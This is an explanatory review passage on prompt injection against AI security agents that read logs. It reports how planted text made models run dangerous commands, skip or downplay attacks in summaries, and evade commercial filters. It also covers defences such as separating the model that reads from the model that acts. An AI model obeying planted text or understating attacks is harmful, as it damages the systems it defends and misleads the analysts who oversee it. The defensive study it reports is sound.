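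Pandey and Bhujang tested how well a model resists planted text when it can only give advice. They generated imitation logs and gave them to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model had to classify entries as harmless or malicious, summarise them, or recommend a remedy. They tried four kinds of planted text against four levels of defence, with 120 malicious entries for each of the 48 combinations of task, text and defence.

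The table shows how often the planted text succeeded. The first figure is the average for the four kinds of text, and the second is for whichever kind worked best.

| Defence | Classifying | Summarising | Recommending a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% / 68% | 38% / 96% | 21% / 39% |
| Labels that mark log fields as untrusted | 8% / 17% | 31% / 75% | 13% / 37% |
| Labels and a filter for suspicious words | 11% / 22% | 19% / 35% | 9% / 21% |
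| Labels and a fixed set of answers | 12% / 33% | 16% / 38% | 8% / 20% |

Summarising was the most vulnerable task. In the 96% case, the summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. None explicitly called the entry harmless, so a monitor that looked only for a wrong verdict would have missed them. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, which gave a summary more ways to fail than a one-word classification. But an integrated agent is still exposed to this weakness, because it depends on summaries whenever it compacts its context.

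Pandey and Bhujang describe the fixed set of answers as their strongest defence because attacks succeeded least often against it on average. But the averages include kinds of text that rarely worked, which an attacker would avoid. Against the most successful kind, fixed answers did about as well as the word filter on two tasks and worse than labels alone on classification.

The model was small and old, was given only imitation logs, and could not check claims against other records, so the results are weak evidence about current agents. They also show how quickly advice can become outdated. The researchers' simulation, based on earlier studies, predicted that the bluntest planted commands would fool an undefended classifier 92% of the time, but those commands never fooled GPT-4o-mini.

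In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models in the role of a debugging agent that reads cloud logs to find faults and can run commands to repair them. Shah planted commands in 32 logs, added 10 harmless logs for comparison, and ran each case five times. The test software intercepted the commands before they could do any damage.

| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran it when told only to report | Ran any dangerous command | Ran one after reading a harmless log |
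|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command exactly as written, but it ran some other dangerous command in 19.4% of the attack runs. It did not do this with the harmless logs, so the planted text probably still influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often with harmless logs as with hostile ones, which suggests that it sometimes made repairs too readily even without an attacker.

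Recognising an attack didn't always prevent harm. Sonnet flagged the planted text in 72% of the runs, and Gemini once removed the most obviously malicious part of a command and ran the rest.

Commercial filters, which scan text for injections before a model reads it, hardly helped. Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none, although both detected the same text when it was outside a log. Amazon's does not inspect what an agent's tools return. Shah suggests the surrounding log entries make the planted text look like ordinary operations.

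Telling the agent only to report worked much better for most models. Removing its ability to run commands would be safer still, because this does not depend on the model following an instruction. Shah's test allowed any command, so it probably overstates the danger to agents with narrower tools. Its method of recognising dangerous commands was also crude.

Filtering telemetry by structure may work better than looking for suspicious words. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which planted telemetry led operations agents to damage the systems they managed. Cleaning the telemetry based on its structure blocked those attacks without harming normal performance.

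### Whether integration makes deception easier

An integrated agent can read a false statement in a log and act on it within the same context window. If the intruder in the bookkeeper's account convinces the agent at 02:30 that the copying is a backup, that belief can determine which logs the agent searches next and whether it locks the account. When the context is later compacted, the summary may describe the copying as a backup and omit that the only evidence was a folder name.

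But the agent can also check the claim against the firm's backup schedule, while an investigator who receives only the folder name cannot. Broad access therefore exposes an agent to more text that might deceive it, but also gives it more evidence it could use to correct its mistakes.

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, describes attacks in which honest agents relay hostile content to one another until it reaches an agent with powerful tools. Every step can look legitimate to the agent that performs it, because the message no longer shows where the content came from. A shared record can preserve the content's origin, but it can also store a false entry that every agent later reads.

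Agreement within the team may mean little too, because the same planted text may fool both the investigator and the verifier.

The research does not establish whether a single agent or a multi-agent system is easier to deceive. Yang and colleagues examined 44 evaluations of multi-agent security. Of these, 21 included an attack that could also have been run against a single agent, but only six of those made the comparison. Another group of 36, which overlaps with the first, examined relationships between agents that have no single-agent equivalent, but only 12 of those tested the effect of changing the relationship.

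Most of the evaluations therefore show that an attack can succeed against a team of agents, but not that using a team makes the attack easier. The missing test would compare a single agent with a team, using the same model, logs, tools and planted text for both, and count false conclusions as well as harmful actions.

### Separating the reader from the actor

Because planted text will sometimes deceive a model, several designs limit what a deceived model can do. In the basic arrangement, the planner can use tools but never reads untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, reads that text instead.

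CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea. As Girrens and Wang explain in *SPA* (2026), its planner turns the user's request into a program before either model reads the untrusted data. The reader then supplies values for the program. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and rules for each tool determine whether the program may pass that value to the tool.

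At the engineering firm, the plan might be to find the session behind an alert, identify the outside address that received the most data, and block that address for 30 minutes. Planted text could not make the system disable the finance director's account, because the plan has no such step, but it could still lead the reader to name the wrong address. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) also concludes, from a formal analysis, that the split stops injected tool calls but not false content in a value that the plan uses.

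*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks such as handling email and bank payments, and on a set of software repairs.

| Tasks and model | Design | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | No defence | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
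| Software repair, GPT-5.2 | No defence | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | No messages from reader to actor | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only half as many tasks as the undefended agent. Hu and colleagues say its score fell from about 35% because they allowed it fewer retries than usual. In the software test, preventing the reader from sending anything to the actor gave complete protection but also prevented any useful work.

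In Hu and colleagues' own design, Twin Agent, the reader follows the actor's progress and sends it a short hint about the next step, limited to 100 characters in the software test and 200 in AgentDojo. They argue that a useful hint can be this brief, while attacks on strong models need long texts. A detector also checks each hint for planted instructions. The design roughly doubled the cost in the software test.

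They then attacked the design with knowledge of how it worked. They took control of the reader every time, and 11 of 232 runs (4.7%) ended in a malicious action. None of those 11 attacks succeeded again when repeated five times each, so they attribute the original successes to chance. An attacker who can keep trying could still succeed by chance. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 62% of the time, though the failed attempts might expose the attacker.

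The form of a message can be restricted as well as its length. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) lets the reader return only restricted kinds of data, such as whole numbers, which cannot contain an instruction. No attacks succeeded in three case studies. The reader could return a session number or a count of gigabytes this way, but not a folder name. The number could still be wrong, but the actor could check it against the original record.

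Even a simple split between reading and tool use can help considerably. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) reports a test in which 649 of 22,899 planted texts succeeded against a single agent. When the researchers had one agent read the email and another use the tools, only two of the 649 still worked, and none did once the second agent received a few fixed fields instead of the original email. But the split was tested only on attacks that had beaten the single agent, and an attacker who knew about it would write different ones.

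### The cost for an investigator

Fixing the plan in advance works better for a request like paying an invoice than for an investigation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that some tasks cannot be planned without seeing the untrusted content, and that letting the planner see it would break the guarantee. Investigations are often like this. A fixed plan would give up the advantage agents had over fixed searches in LEGION and APTInvestBench.

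Strict rules about trusted data also keep agents from finishing some tasks. Girrens and Wang tested a system that sets its plan in advance, with and without checks on where each value came from. The checks reduced successful attacks from four in 949 (0.4%) to none, but completed tasks fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checks stopped about half of all runs, usually because the plan used outside data in an action that required trusted data. The test used planted instructions, so it may understate the benefit of checks that are also meant to catch false facts.

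In a SOC, the intruder may have influenced almost any record, so a rule against acting on untrusted records would block many justified lockouts. Girrens and Wang suggest labelling individual fields instead of whole records. The engineering firm could then trust the session number and the amount of data, which its servers supplied, but check the folder name.

The firm could also let the investigator search freely and leave containment to a separate program. The investigator would send that program only the account, the session number and the outside address, and the program would confirm from the original records that the session existed and was sending data there. This restores a handoff that integration was meant to remove, and the firm would lose some useful context in it. But planted text could not trigger a lockout without evidence from fields the intruder does not control.

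### Text that persuades the agent to do nothing

Separating the investigator from the containment program protects against harmful actions, but an intruder usually gains more when the defender does nothing. If the investigator mistakes the theft for a backup because of a folder name, it never sends a request, and the containment program has nothing to check. The tests of CaMeL, Twin Agent and OpenClaw counted harmful actions, so their low attack rates do not show that separation would prevent this mistake.

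Pandey and Bhujang's study did measure missed and understated attacks, so it is more relevant here despite using an old model. They recommend that a model cite the specific fields that support any harmless verdict, and advise inaction only when software can check that evidence. At the engineering firm, the case would stay open unless the backup schedule had an entry matching the backup explanation.

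This rule would also leave many harmless alerts open, because they have no clear record to explain them. An employee who signs in while travelling, for example, may not have told anyone about the trip. The open alerts would go to the same small group of analysts whose workload the agent was supposed to reduce.

An agent's false conclusions can also persist after a case is closed. Girrens and Wang describe an agent that stores an invoice with an attacker's account number on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. A security agent might similarly record, wrongly, that the bookkeeper's large uploads are backups and then ignore the next theft. Deleting the original log entry would not remove that memory. Yang and colleagues found that researchers test recovery from such lasting effects less directly than prevention and containment.

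### One fault everywhere at once

Many defences can fail together if they share a model or depend on a powerful central component. If several thousand firms buy agents built on the same model, planted text that deceives one agent may deceive the others. Using different models can reduce this risk because models can react very differently to the same text, as the range from 0% to 86% in Shah's results shows. But a badly chosen second model could be weaker than the first, which is a particular problem if it can act without the first one's agreement.

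A defender can fail without an attacker being involved. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that has deep access to its customers' computers. The update crashed millions of Windows machines, including some at airlines and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew it within two hours, but many of the computers could no longer start normally, and staff had to repair them by hand.

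The outage shows that a defensive tool with powerful access can cause enormous disruption when the same fault reaches every customer at once, and that withdrawing the fault does not undo the damage. It is not evidence about how AI agents behave, because no language model made a bad decision and nobody deceived the software. Nor does it show that integrated defences fail more often than staged ones. A staged pipeline can also depend on a single privileged product, and for many customers the CrowdStrike software was one of several components.

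Yang and colleagues found little direct evidence about failures of central control in AI agents. They note that centralisation can give defenders a better view of the system but make a failure more damaging. An agent's failure could also be harder to notice than a crash. If a model update made the agent slightly more likely to take folder names at face value, every customer's screens would look normal while it closed cases it should have pursued.

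A firm can limit both kinds of failure by trying each new version on a few machines and replaying old attacks against it before using it everywhere. The firm can also limit how much the agent may do before a person steps in. An agent that wrongly locked one account every two seconds would lock 300 in ten minutes, whereas a limit of ten an hour would stop it after 20 seconds. The same limit would hold the agent back if an intruder had taken over 50 accounts, so the firm would need someone on call who could raise it. The firm would also need a way to unlock accounts without the agent.
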